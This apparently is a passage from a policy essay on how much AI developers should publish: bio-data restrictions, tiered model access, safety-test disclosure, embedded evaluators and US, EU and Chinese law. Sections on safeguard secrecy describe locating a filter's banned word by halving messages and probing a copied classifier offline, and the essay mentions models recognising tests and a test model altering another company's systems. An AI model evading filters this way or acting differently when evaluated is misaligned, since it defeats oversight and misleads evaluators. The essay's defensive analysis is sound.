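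Restrictions would have delayed some of the early work more than the rest. A genome without notes on what its parts do would be BDL-1 data, so a vaccine designer might have needed only to log in and state a purpose. But Pannu says the researcher in China who released the sequence did not ask the government's permission. A rule requiring him to use an approved database could have slowed him down or given officials a reason to stop him.

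Vaccine designers also relied on older research. Pannu explains that they knew to target the spike protein because scientists had studied the related virus behind the SARS outbreak years earlier. An exemption that starts with a new outbreak cannot make up for research that nobody did beforehand. The proposal would let approved scientists keep working with restricted data, and it targets datasets, so a general finding about the spike protein could probably still have appeared in a journal. But if getting access takes months, fewer scientists will bother, and some of the knowledge needed in the next outbreak may not exist.

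The exemption as written is therefore probably too slow. It would work better if restrictions lapsed automatically as soon as doctors confirmed a new virus in patients, and a panel could restore them later. Keeping data restricted until a panel acts causes the most delay when officials know the least.

Automatic exemptions are also risky because data released in an emergency stays public afterwards. It would include some of the most informative data about a virus newly shown to spread among people. A compromise would be to publish genomes and basic findings at once, and give any qualified laboratory same-day access to the most sensitive functional data without letting it copy the data. That could satisfy most vaccine designers, but only if a secure system for this access existed and had enough computing power before the outbreak began.

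Whoever runs such a system would have a lot of power over research. GISAID, a large database of viral sequences, requires users to register and accept its terms. Think Global Health's *To finish the pandemic agreement WHO needs a trustworthy viral database* reports that GISAID has cut off leading research initiatives without justification. Bloomfield and colleagues propose deadlines for access decisions and a right of appeal. These would help in normal times but could still take too long in the first weeks of an epidemic.

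### Controlling data or controlling tools

Another approach is to leave the training data unrestricted and limit who can use the models. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organisation, divides biological AI tools into four levels of risk. Under this framework, users must meet stricter requirements to download a model than to use it through an API, where the developer can monitor them.

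| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who can have the full model | Who can use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with others | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model trained on many kinds of organism, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
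| 4, high | Trained on genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

At level 2, a developer might only check an email address and an affiliation. At level 4, it would also look at funding documents or contact a colleague who knows about the project. Carter and Butchello warn that such checks can favour researchers at rich, established institutions over those elsewhere, particularly in poorer countries. An API can partly offset this by letting people without expensive hardware or much technical skill use the tool.

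The two approaches overlap. Keeping a model's weights secret achieves little if its code and training data are public and others can afford to retrain it. Carter and Butchello also treat new experimental data as a reason to put a tool at a higher level. If the data is not public, a developer can control access to the model partly by controlling access to the data.

Data controls affect even developers who would ignore any rule about releasing models, because those developers need the data too. These controls also take effect before anyone has trained a dangerous model. But they do little about data that is already public, and they will fail if models can generalise from the data that remains available. Tool controls work regardless of what data a model was trained on, and a developer can tighten them when tests reveal a new danger. They fail once someone publishes the weights or builds a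 similar tool without restrictions.

Tool controls also depend on thousands of developers, many of them in universities. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), another post from the University of Virginia, observes that promotion committees reward academics for open code and weights, and would mostly not count a managed release as a contribution. A small laboratory would also have to pay to keep a managed release running for years. Data controls involve fewer parties, because relatively few laboratories can produce the most dangerous data.

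For that reason, data controls seem better suited to new functional data about the worst pathogens, and tool controls seem better suited to models that are dangerous even though they were trained on ordinary data. A model trained on BDL-4 data would need both. Neither would do much about Evo 2, because its weights and training set are already public. *Evo 2: One Year Later*, an update from the model's developer, Arc Institute, reports that the dataset had been downloaded more than 48,000 times.

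### What outsiders have found in open datasets

Restricting data makes it harder for outsiders to discover problems in it. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory examined LAION-5B, a public list of more than 5 billion links to images with captions. Developers had used it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. Thiel found more than 3,200 suspected images of child sexual abuse, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION, the German nonprofit that published the list, withdrew it and released a cleaned version in 2024.

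Also in 2023, the journalist Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that more than 170,000 books, many still under copyright, were in Books3, a collection of pirated books that formed part of the Pile. Several companies had said they trained models on Books3. Reisner could identify the books because the collection was public, and authors could then check whether it included their work.

Outsiders can sometimes learn what is in a secret dataset, but it usually takes far more effort than examining a public one. Authors who sued Anthropic established that the company had downloaded over seven million pirated copies of books, but they needed lawyers and a court's power to demand documents. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Someone who suspects that a company's private dataset contains abuse images has no comparable way to check.

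Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to evaluate the abilities a model may gain from its training data, as *The time window before biological AI spreads* points out. Someone who knows that a developer left out data on human viruses can test whether the exclusion worked, but if the dataset is secret, they have to trust the developer's description of it.

These discoveries are a strong argument for opening the large collections of web text and images that general models learn from, but a weaker one for letting everyone keep a copy. LAION's list helped Thiel find abuse images, but it also gave anyone who downloaded it working links to some of them. A developer could let outsiders search a dataset and count its contents without giving them a copy, as the ROOTS tool does for text. Such a tool has to be open to critics as well as friendly researchers, and it has to cover the data the developer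 actually used.

The same method would work for pathogen data in a trusted research environment. An auditor could run a program there to check whether a dataset contains what its owner claims, and take away the result but none of the sequences. This would be slower than downloading the data, and fewer people would do it, but those drawbacks are probably acceptable for BDL-3 and BDL-4 data. In a collection of ordinary web pages, the main dangers are illegal images, private details and stolen books. Developers should remove the material that would harm people if it were public, then publish as much of the rest as the law allows.

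## How much documentation and safety testing should be public?

If a developer keeps a dataset or a model's weights private, outsiders may have only the data card or model card to judge them by. Documentation is therefore most valuable when a developer publishes little else. It is also usually the least risky artefact to publish. For example, reading that a model answers 70% of chemistry questions correctly doesn't give anyone access to the model or teach them any chemistry.

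The contents of a document matter more than its title. If a technical report is detailed enough for a rival to repeat the training, the developer should assess it as a method. Test questions, unpatched flaws, system prompts, descriptions of safeguards and detailed results on dangerous capabilities also need care.

### Test results and test questions

A developer that tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon produces a score, a description of the test and transcripts of the model's answers. The score is nearly always safe to publish. The transcripts may be unsafe because a correct answer to a dangerous question is itself dangerous, and the testers will have marked which answers are correct. The description is riskier than the score but less risky than the transcripts, since it may include the prompts and tools that made the model perform best.

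The developer can publish the model's score, the score of human experts on the same test, and an account of how hard the testers tried. It can show the transcripts only to a government institute or an outside evaluator.

Even a bare score could help a criminal choose between models, but that is a weak reason to withhold scores, because defenders need the same comparison to know what they are facing and a criminal can get a rough answer by trying the models. A bigger worry is that a developer who must publish every alarming result has a reason to stop looking for them. The evaluator METR acknowledged this problem in a note on what companies should disclose, according to a machine-written summary by Pulse Augur. METR proposed that companies could share some findings only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

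Publishing test questions mainly makes the test less reliable, because the questions can end up in training data and later models may answer them from memory. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model can solve 60% of such problems without having memorised the answers. If it has memorised 25 answers, it gets those right plus 60% of the other 75, and scores 70 instead of 60. Inflated scores on a test of dangerous knowledge make the model look more dangerous than it is, which is the safer mistake, but on a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, they make it look safer than it is.

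A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. METR (2026) raised this concern in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6, and thought this behaviour might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment. Publishing full descriptions of such tests could make them easier for later models to recognise.

The people who run a test can publish the method, the scores and a few sample questions, keep the other questions private, and release old questions once they have written new ones. Outsiders can't check the private questions for mistakes, so at least a few independent reviewers should see them. Developers can also measure how much of a public test was in their training data and publish the figure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the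 13 companies it scored did this adequately.

### Unpatched flaws and system prompts

A tester may find a way around a model's safeguards, or a model may find a flaw in someone else's software. The usual practice is responsible disclosure, in which the finder warns the maker first and publishes the flaw after allowing time for repairs. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, explain that publication matters too, because it informs everyone the flaw affected and helps other designers avoid the same mistake.

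During the delay, the finder can publish how many flaws it found and how serious they are. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of its full report, which is a short code calculated from the text. The hash reveals nothing useful about the flaws, but when the report comes out, anyone can use it to confirm that the finder had written the report by the time it published the hash.

Any delay in disclosing a flaw needs a deadline, or a company could leave the flaw unrepaired and its customers uninformed for years. The developer of an open-weight model can't repair downloaded copies, so it should promptly tell users which versions are affected and what protection they can add, but withhold the exact prompts that break the safeguards.

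A system prompt is much less sensitive, because most prompts are largely ordinary guidance on tone, format and subject matter. Users can often get a chatbot to repeat its prompt anyway, so secrecy won't protect a company for long if it makes the mistake of putting a password there or relying on one line of the prompt to prevent a dangerous answer.

Publishing a chatbot's system prompt lets users see whether the company has told it to favour certain products or avoid certain subjects. Wan and colleagues include publication of the prompt among the 100 items on which they score companies. A company could publish nearly all of the prompt, remove the few lines that describe how the company detects abuse, and mark where it removed them.

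### Does secrecy protect a safeguard?

The argument against relying on secrecy for protection goes back at least to 1883, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy got hold of the system. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later put the idea as "the enemy knows the system being used". A bank, for example, can tell everyone which cipher it uses as long as it keeps the key secret.

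Hall and colleagues accept that hiding the design of a well-built system can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy. An attacker may find a flaw even in a secret design, while researchers who would have reported it have nothing to examine. Hall and colleagues add that decades of experience show secrecy indirectly weakens designs, presumably because engineers take less care when they expect nobody to look. But they also cite the security specialist Bruce Schneier's warning that publishing code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the flaws promptly.

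The filter in *Deep Ignorance*, which removed text about biological threats from a model's training data, passes Kerckhoffs's test fairly well. An attacker who reads how the filter works learns what kind of text is missing, but still has to find that text and train the model on it. Publishing the design gives up little protection, and it lets other developers use and improve the filter.

A secret list of forbidden words on a hosted chatbot fails the test. The company has a good reason to hide the list, since anyone who has it can choose other words, but an attacker can also work it out. If the chatbot blocks a 64-word message because of a single word, the attacker can find that word in six tries by sending half the message, seeing whether it gets through, and continuing to halve the part that contains the word. On a service that allows unlimited tries, the list might stay secret for a few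 hours. It lasts longer if the company notices the blocked messages and closes the account, but then much of the protection comes from monitoring.

Many AI safeguards fall between these two. One example is a safety classifier, a model that screens messages for dangerous content. An attacker gains little from knowing that a company uses one, but with a copy of its weights, the attacker can try millions of phrasings on a private computer until one gets through, and the company sees none of the failed attempts. The company can therefore describe the classifier and what it is meant to block, but should keep its weights and exact settings private.

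Hall and colleagues think that AI raises problems that other security-critical systems do not. They note that researchers often have to reason from a deep-learning system's inputs and outputs because they can't take it apart, and that some of the risks are hard to define in a rigorous model. Nobody can define a request that would help someone build a weapon as exactly as a cryptographer can define what a cipher has to prevent. Repairs are also less certain than in ordinary software, where a patch can remove a flaw completely, because training a model to refuse one phrasing may leave many similar ones that still work.

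These differences weaken the case for publishing every detail of an AI safeguard, but they don't make secrecy more reliable. Hall and colleagues never argued that security requires full disclosure. A developer can apply Kerckhoffs's principle to its testing by giving testers the full design and publishing how often they get past the safeguard. Suppose a safeguard stops 99% of attacks by people who don't know how it works and 60% of attacks by people who do. The developer should plan for 60%, because it can't know who has worked out the design.

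### What companies disclose

The third yearly edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Wan and colleagues published in December 2025, scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they reveal. Of its 100 indicators, 34 concern the resources that went into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including tests of its abilities and risks, and 36 concern how people use it after release. Seven companies described their practices in reports to the researchers. For the other six, the researchers used AI agents to help collect public information and checked each item by hand.

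The average score was just under 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. Part of this fall may be due to changes in the method, because Wan and colleagues changed many indicators and added companies the index had not scored before. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14.

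IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies that published their models' weights were not necessarily open about anything else. Two developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so a low score partly reflects how little effort a company made to take part.

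Companies revealed least about training data, the computing power used for training, how people use their models, and the effects on the economy. They were more willing to publish test results, but often left out the methods and details outsiders would need to repeat the tests.

### How much of what they withhold is dangerous?

On a generous count, only about fifteen of the index's 100 indicators involve disclosing something that could help a person misuse a model, get around its safeguards or copy it, such as its weights, its training code or the measures that protect it from theft. Most of the rest cover matters such as water use, the pay of data workers, or the countries where people use the model. A company may have commercial or legal reasons to keep these private, but publishing them wouldn't plausibly help someone build a weapon.

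IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic. IBM sells mainly to other businesses and does not compete to build the most capable models, so its training details are worth less to rivals.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company keeps some safety information private because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Readers can't tell how much is withheld for each reason unless the company gives the reason for each omission.

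Commercial and safety reasons for secrecy can overlap. Publishing a training method may help a rival and also speed up a race that makes everyone less safe. That argument justifies withholding the details of a method, but not a general finding about risk. A company can also easily use it to describe almost any trade secret as a danger to the public.

### Outside readers with privileged access

A developer can let trusted outsiders read what it won't publish and report their conclusions. METR, for example, read an unredacted copy of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and commented on the cuts in the public version. In such arrangements, the developer usually has some right to remove parts of what the outsiders write.

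Early redactions seem to have been modest. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it cut details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background about an interim report. Sato, a METR staff member, wrote that none of these cuts affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it explicitly notes.

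In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its offices and internal tools, similar to what its own staff have. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot veto publication of their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

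Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had no veto, but it had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The work had begun in August, before Anthropic announced the new access, so later reports may have different terms.

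Most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). A government deciding whether to slow AI development might act very differently if the figure were 1.3 rather than 3, but outsiders can't see much of the evidence that would help narrow the range.

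Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the same grounds. The stated reason was therefore to avoid helping rivals, rather than to keep instructions from criminals. Anthropic may have removed so much more than the four companies had in the spring because evidence about how fast a laboratory improves its models is close to its trade secrets.

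The arrangement still told the public something new. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, Anthropic was less certain and added that it might plausibly have exceeded that factor. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. That number could hardly have helped anyone copy Anthropic's methods.

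METR could also disagree with Anthropic publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### OpenAI's agreements

In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, describes the work as a pilot. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

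Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work essential to the agreement. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail, including that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and that Transluce takes no payment.

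The table compares their terms with those of METR's November report on Anthropic. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for Apollo Research.

| Assessment | What the developer can keep out of the report | What the assessor can say about the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether a finding depended heavily on it |
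| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, on request, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request; all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

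Apollo Research also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This could keep one engineer's mistaken impression out of a report. It could also keep out an accurate warning that OpenAI would rather not confirm, although Apollo can say that OpenAI declined.

A right to redact "non-public information" hardly limits what a company can remove, because almost everything an assessor learns inside a company is non-public. The ban on redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable is better, but a company can nearly always find another reason. It would be clearer to list the permitted grounds, such as a risk of misuse, a trade secret or someone's privacy, and let the assessor mark each gap with the ground the company gave. Readers could then see how much material was removed because the company said it was dangerous.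 No common rule requires this. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not just a verdict. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, gives three reasons. Companies could learn one another's safety practices in enough detail to try them. Scientists who don't profit from faster development could join the debate about standards. Outsiders could also tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable, and METR did not publish the prompts it used in that investigation.

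The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction in OpenAI's agreements. A company may use a model for its own research long before releasing it, or may never release it. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, but can report its findings only to OpenAI and to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive them in full. The committee can press OpenAI to act, but other developers, customers and independent scientists won't know there is anything to ask about. Transluce could warn them without revealing how the model works if the agreement let it publish at least the type and severity of any serious problem.

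## Who decides, and what does the law require?

A developer that decides what to publish nearly always has money at stake. A company that sells access to a closed model earns more if nobody else can run it, so it has a reason to overstate the danger of publishing the weights. A company that gives its weights away may understate the danger because it hopes to win customers for its hosting service. Suppliers also have a financial interest. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to people who run models, so it gains when more people can run one.

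In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues asked researchers to consider publishing less when others could misuse their work. They also warned against citing misuse to justify more secrecy than the danger requires, for instance when the real motive is to stay ahead of competitors. They wanted anyone who changed their publication practices to publicly explain why.

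### Telling a safety reason from a commercial one

A company's motives are often mixed and hard to prove, so asking whether outsiders can check its stated reason is more useful. A checkable reason includes a threat, a baseline and a review date.

If a company withholds the code it used to train a model to find software flaws and says only that publishing it would be irresponsible, that statement deserves little weight because nobody can check it. The company could instead say that a criminal group with $1 million could use the code to make a public model much better at hacking, that the best code already available gives about half the improvement, and that it will review the decision in six months. A security researcher could then measure what the public code does, and anyone could ask for the review when it was due.

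The company's own conduct is also evidence of why it keeps a method secret. If it calls the method too dangerous to describe but lets every engineer open the file, or sells the dangerous ability to any customer who pays, it is probably more worried about rivals than about criminals.

A decision to publish should pass the same test. The developer should say which attackers it considered, what they could already do, and what result would make it withhold the next version. DeepMind's six-month embargo on "strategic" papers has a time limit but no stated threat. Z.AI gave both a threat and a date when it delayed the weights of GLM-5.3.

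A company can give a specific and plausible reason for a decision it actually made to protect its profits. Someone outside the company has to check its claims, and the law can require the company to cooperate.

### What the law covers, part by part

The table compares US federal rules with two laws that impose clearer duties. SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, covers the most capable models, and the AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI.

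| Artefact | US federal rules | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Voluntary testing before release, reportedly not for open-weight models | No limit on publishing; the largest developers must explain how they secure unreleased weights | No general ban; the most powerful models need testing and risk reduction |
| Training data | No general duty to publish | No duty to publish | A public summary, even for open models |
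| Methods and code | Export rules mostly leave published material alone | No duty to publish | A description for regulators who ask, except for weaker open models |
| Safety documentation | No general duty to publish | A safety framework and a report on each new model, with some redactions | Mostly for regulators rather than the public |

The federal position has changed a lot since July 2024, when NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being. NTIA looked at marginal risk and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the most capable models, judge it against set indicators, and stay ready to restrict weights if the risk grew.

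This advice put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted restrictions. It was reasonable for the models of 2024, but monitoring published models can only inform decisions about later ones. Monitoring therefore protects the public only if the government notices a trend toward dangerous models before someone publishes one.

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), shifts the government's attention to the period before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that the section setting out this process does not authorise mandatory licensing.

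The order's test is narrower than the frameworks that researchers have proposed. It measures what a model can do in one field, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. It also does not account for what attackers could do without the model.

The White House has not published the framework for carrying out the order, so it is unclear which models are covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Three people familiar with the policy said that it exempts open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Hess (2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*) describes the exemption as one for US companies, but MacCarthy (2026, *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*) thinks it seems to include Chinese models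 too.

Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, but it is much harder to see how a criminal would benefit from knowing whether open-weight models are exempt.

### Export controls and published weights

MacCarthy calls the framework "voluntary in name only", because a company that refuses to cooperate must worry about export controls. Anthropic had already faced them on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, even inside the United States. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon had told officials about a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks.

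Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. Two weeks later, Commerce let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

The legal basis for the order was doubtful. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national can count as an export, even in the United States. But someone who uses a hosted model receives only its answers, not its weights or code. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that in 2016 the Commerce Department said potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a technique called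 distillation. This argument is doubtful, according to the essay, because the rules do not treat finished software as a release of its source code, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the code from the software.

Handing over the weights themselves would probably count as a release of technology. But the rules exempt software that is already widely available, so they stop applying once the weights are public. Export controls therefore fit unpublished weights well, hosted services poorly and published weights hardly at all.

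The US government accepted this limit when it first tried to control weights. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a licence category for the weights of advanced closed models but left out open-weight models, since nobody could contain them after publication. The government never enforced the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* formally cancelled it in November 2026.

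This gives companies an incentive to publish their weights. A company that hosts its model, watches its users and can close their accounts may need a licence, while a company that gives up all control by publishing the weights may not. Few companies would give away a valuable model just to avoid needing a licence, but the law should not reward the less controllable option.

Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, such as computing power. The November rule adds restrictions on chips for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. This could make it harder for those companies to train a new model or run a very large one, but it would do little to limit the use of a small model that runs on a laptop.

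### The European Union and California

The AI Act normally requires the developer of a general-purpose model to prepare technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. A developer is exempt if it publishes the weights and basic information about the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The exemption does not cover the most powerful models. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

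The exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the serious risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act lets the European Commission enforce these duties from August 2026. As a last resort, the Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, but if the weights have been published, people could keep using the copies they already have.

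The number of calculations is easy to measure but is only a rough guide to danger, as Z.AI's gains from further training show. The Act partly accounts for this by letting the Commission add models below the threshold.

SB 53 relies on disclosure. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Before or when they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and says how much outside evaluators were involved. Publishing weights counts as releasing a model, so developers of open-weight models have the same duties.

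The law also does not count the risk from information a model gives out if people can already find much the same information somewhere other than an AI model. A developer can therefore use a public textbook as the baseline for comparison, but not a rival's chatbot. For information, this prevents the "boiling frog" problem, in which the baseline rises with every release.

Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is an advantage over redaction terms that evaluators negotiate privately, because readers can learn whether a redaction protects the public or the company's profits. Readers learn less if companies give several reasons for every redaction.

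SB 53 does not require a company to withhold anything. A developer could report a serious risk truthfully, publish the weights anyway and still comply, as long as its own framework allowed it. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small for a company with revenue above $500 million. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier models, which, like SB 53, are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

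### China's choice

Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models, so decisions in Beijing affect which models are openly available to everyone. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. It is unclear whether they cover a developer that only publishes a weight file, but they do cover a company that uses the file to run a chatbot for the public there.

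Shen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post in July that China was weighing the security risks of open weights against an innovation strategy that had been crucial to competing with the United States. Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, said that as the cyber and biological risks of these models approach those of Anthropic's Mythos, China "may make the same calculation as the US" and find them too dangerous to release. Z.AI published GLM-5.3 the following month, so China had not stopped such releases by then.

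American politicians see the strategy as more hostile. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, calls open-weight distribution a deliberate effort, supported by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. If that is right, China has a strong reason to keep publishing. But it would also have to deal with criminals who used the models against Chinese hospitals and banks.

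If China restricted the public release of its models, both the marginal risk and the benefits of American releases would rise, because US developers could no longer expect an equivalent Chinese model to be public within months.

### Should the United States exempt open-weight models?

Supporters of the exemption mainly cite competition with China. Many universities, start-ups and governments cannot afford to build a frontier model or depend on an expensive closed one, so they will build on open models from any country. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China, and would move these users to Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the US economy, and that no American alternative offers the price and performance customers want.

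Controls on closed models can have the same effect. According to an August letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" gives companies more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models. William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that earlier strict controls, including those on night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption, encouraged foreign competitors. He also thinks loose controls let dangerous technology reach adversaries, and he sees neither option as clearly better.

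In July, 32 technology companies and industry groups argued in a joint statement that open weights strengthen competition and let defenders use models as capable as those of attackers (Xinhua, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*, 2026). They accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that developers lose control of weights they release. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, which profit from open models in different ways, but also OpenAI, which earns most of its money from closed ones. More than 230 other companies and organisations have backed the statement, according to Lawfare.

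These are good arguments against banning open-weight models, but much weaker arguments against testing them. A developer that had to wait up to 30 days would lose some customers, but the delay would probably not decide whether the world builds on American or Chinese models.

The order's tests are useful even if anyone can strip the safeguards from a published model, because they measure the model's cyber abilities, which remain after an attacker has removed the safeguards. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss was useful for the same reason. Some supporters think removable safeguards make testing pointless. MacCarthy gives them a weaker reply, that people can sometimes remove a closed model's safeguards too.

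Models below the NSA's threshold need no review, whether open or closed. The threshold therefore already accounts for another defence of the exemption, that open models are less capable than the best closed ones. The exemption affects only open-weight models above the threshold, which most need testing. In this respect the reported US policy is the reverse of the EU's, which relaxes the rules for weaker open models and applies them in full to the most powerful.

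In MacCarthy's example, a company misconfigured a cybersecurity test of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which let the model reach the internet and alter another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the reported exemption, version 1.2 could be exempt from a review that version 1.1 would need, only because anyone could download it.

Timing also counts against the exemption, since a developer can withdraw a closed model after launch, as Anthropic did, but cannot withdraw published weights.

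The government would also have to decide what to do about models that fail their assessments. MacCarthy wants to ban them. The journalist Tony Peng objects that weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy answers that most people get models from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on big cloud services, which US law can reach. A ban would probably keep a dangerous model away from most casual users, but not from a well-resourced group with its own hardware. Peng's objection is much weaker when the developer has not yet published the weights, because no copies are circulating.

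The better policy is to exempt weaker open-weight models from testing and test the strongest before publication. The main objection is that a government that can delay a release on the basis of secret tests could punish a company it dislikes. Developers of closed models face the same risk, and published rules and a right of appeal would reduce it more than exempting all open-weight models would.

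### The position in December 2026

Congress has not settled the question. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were pending on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who tests the models | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|
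| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside AI companies | Set safety standards, limit how fast capabilities grow and make developers liable for some harms |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Require approval before the release of an advanced model |
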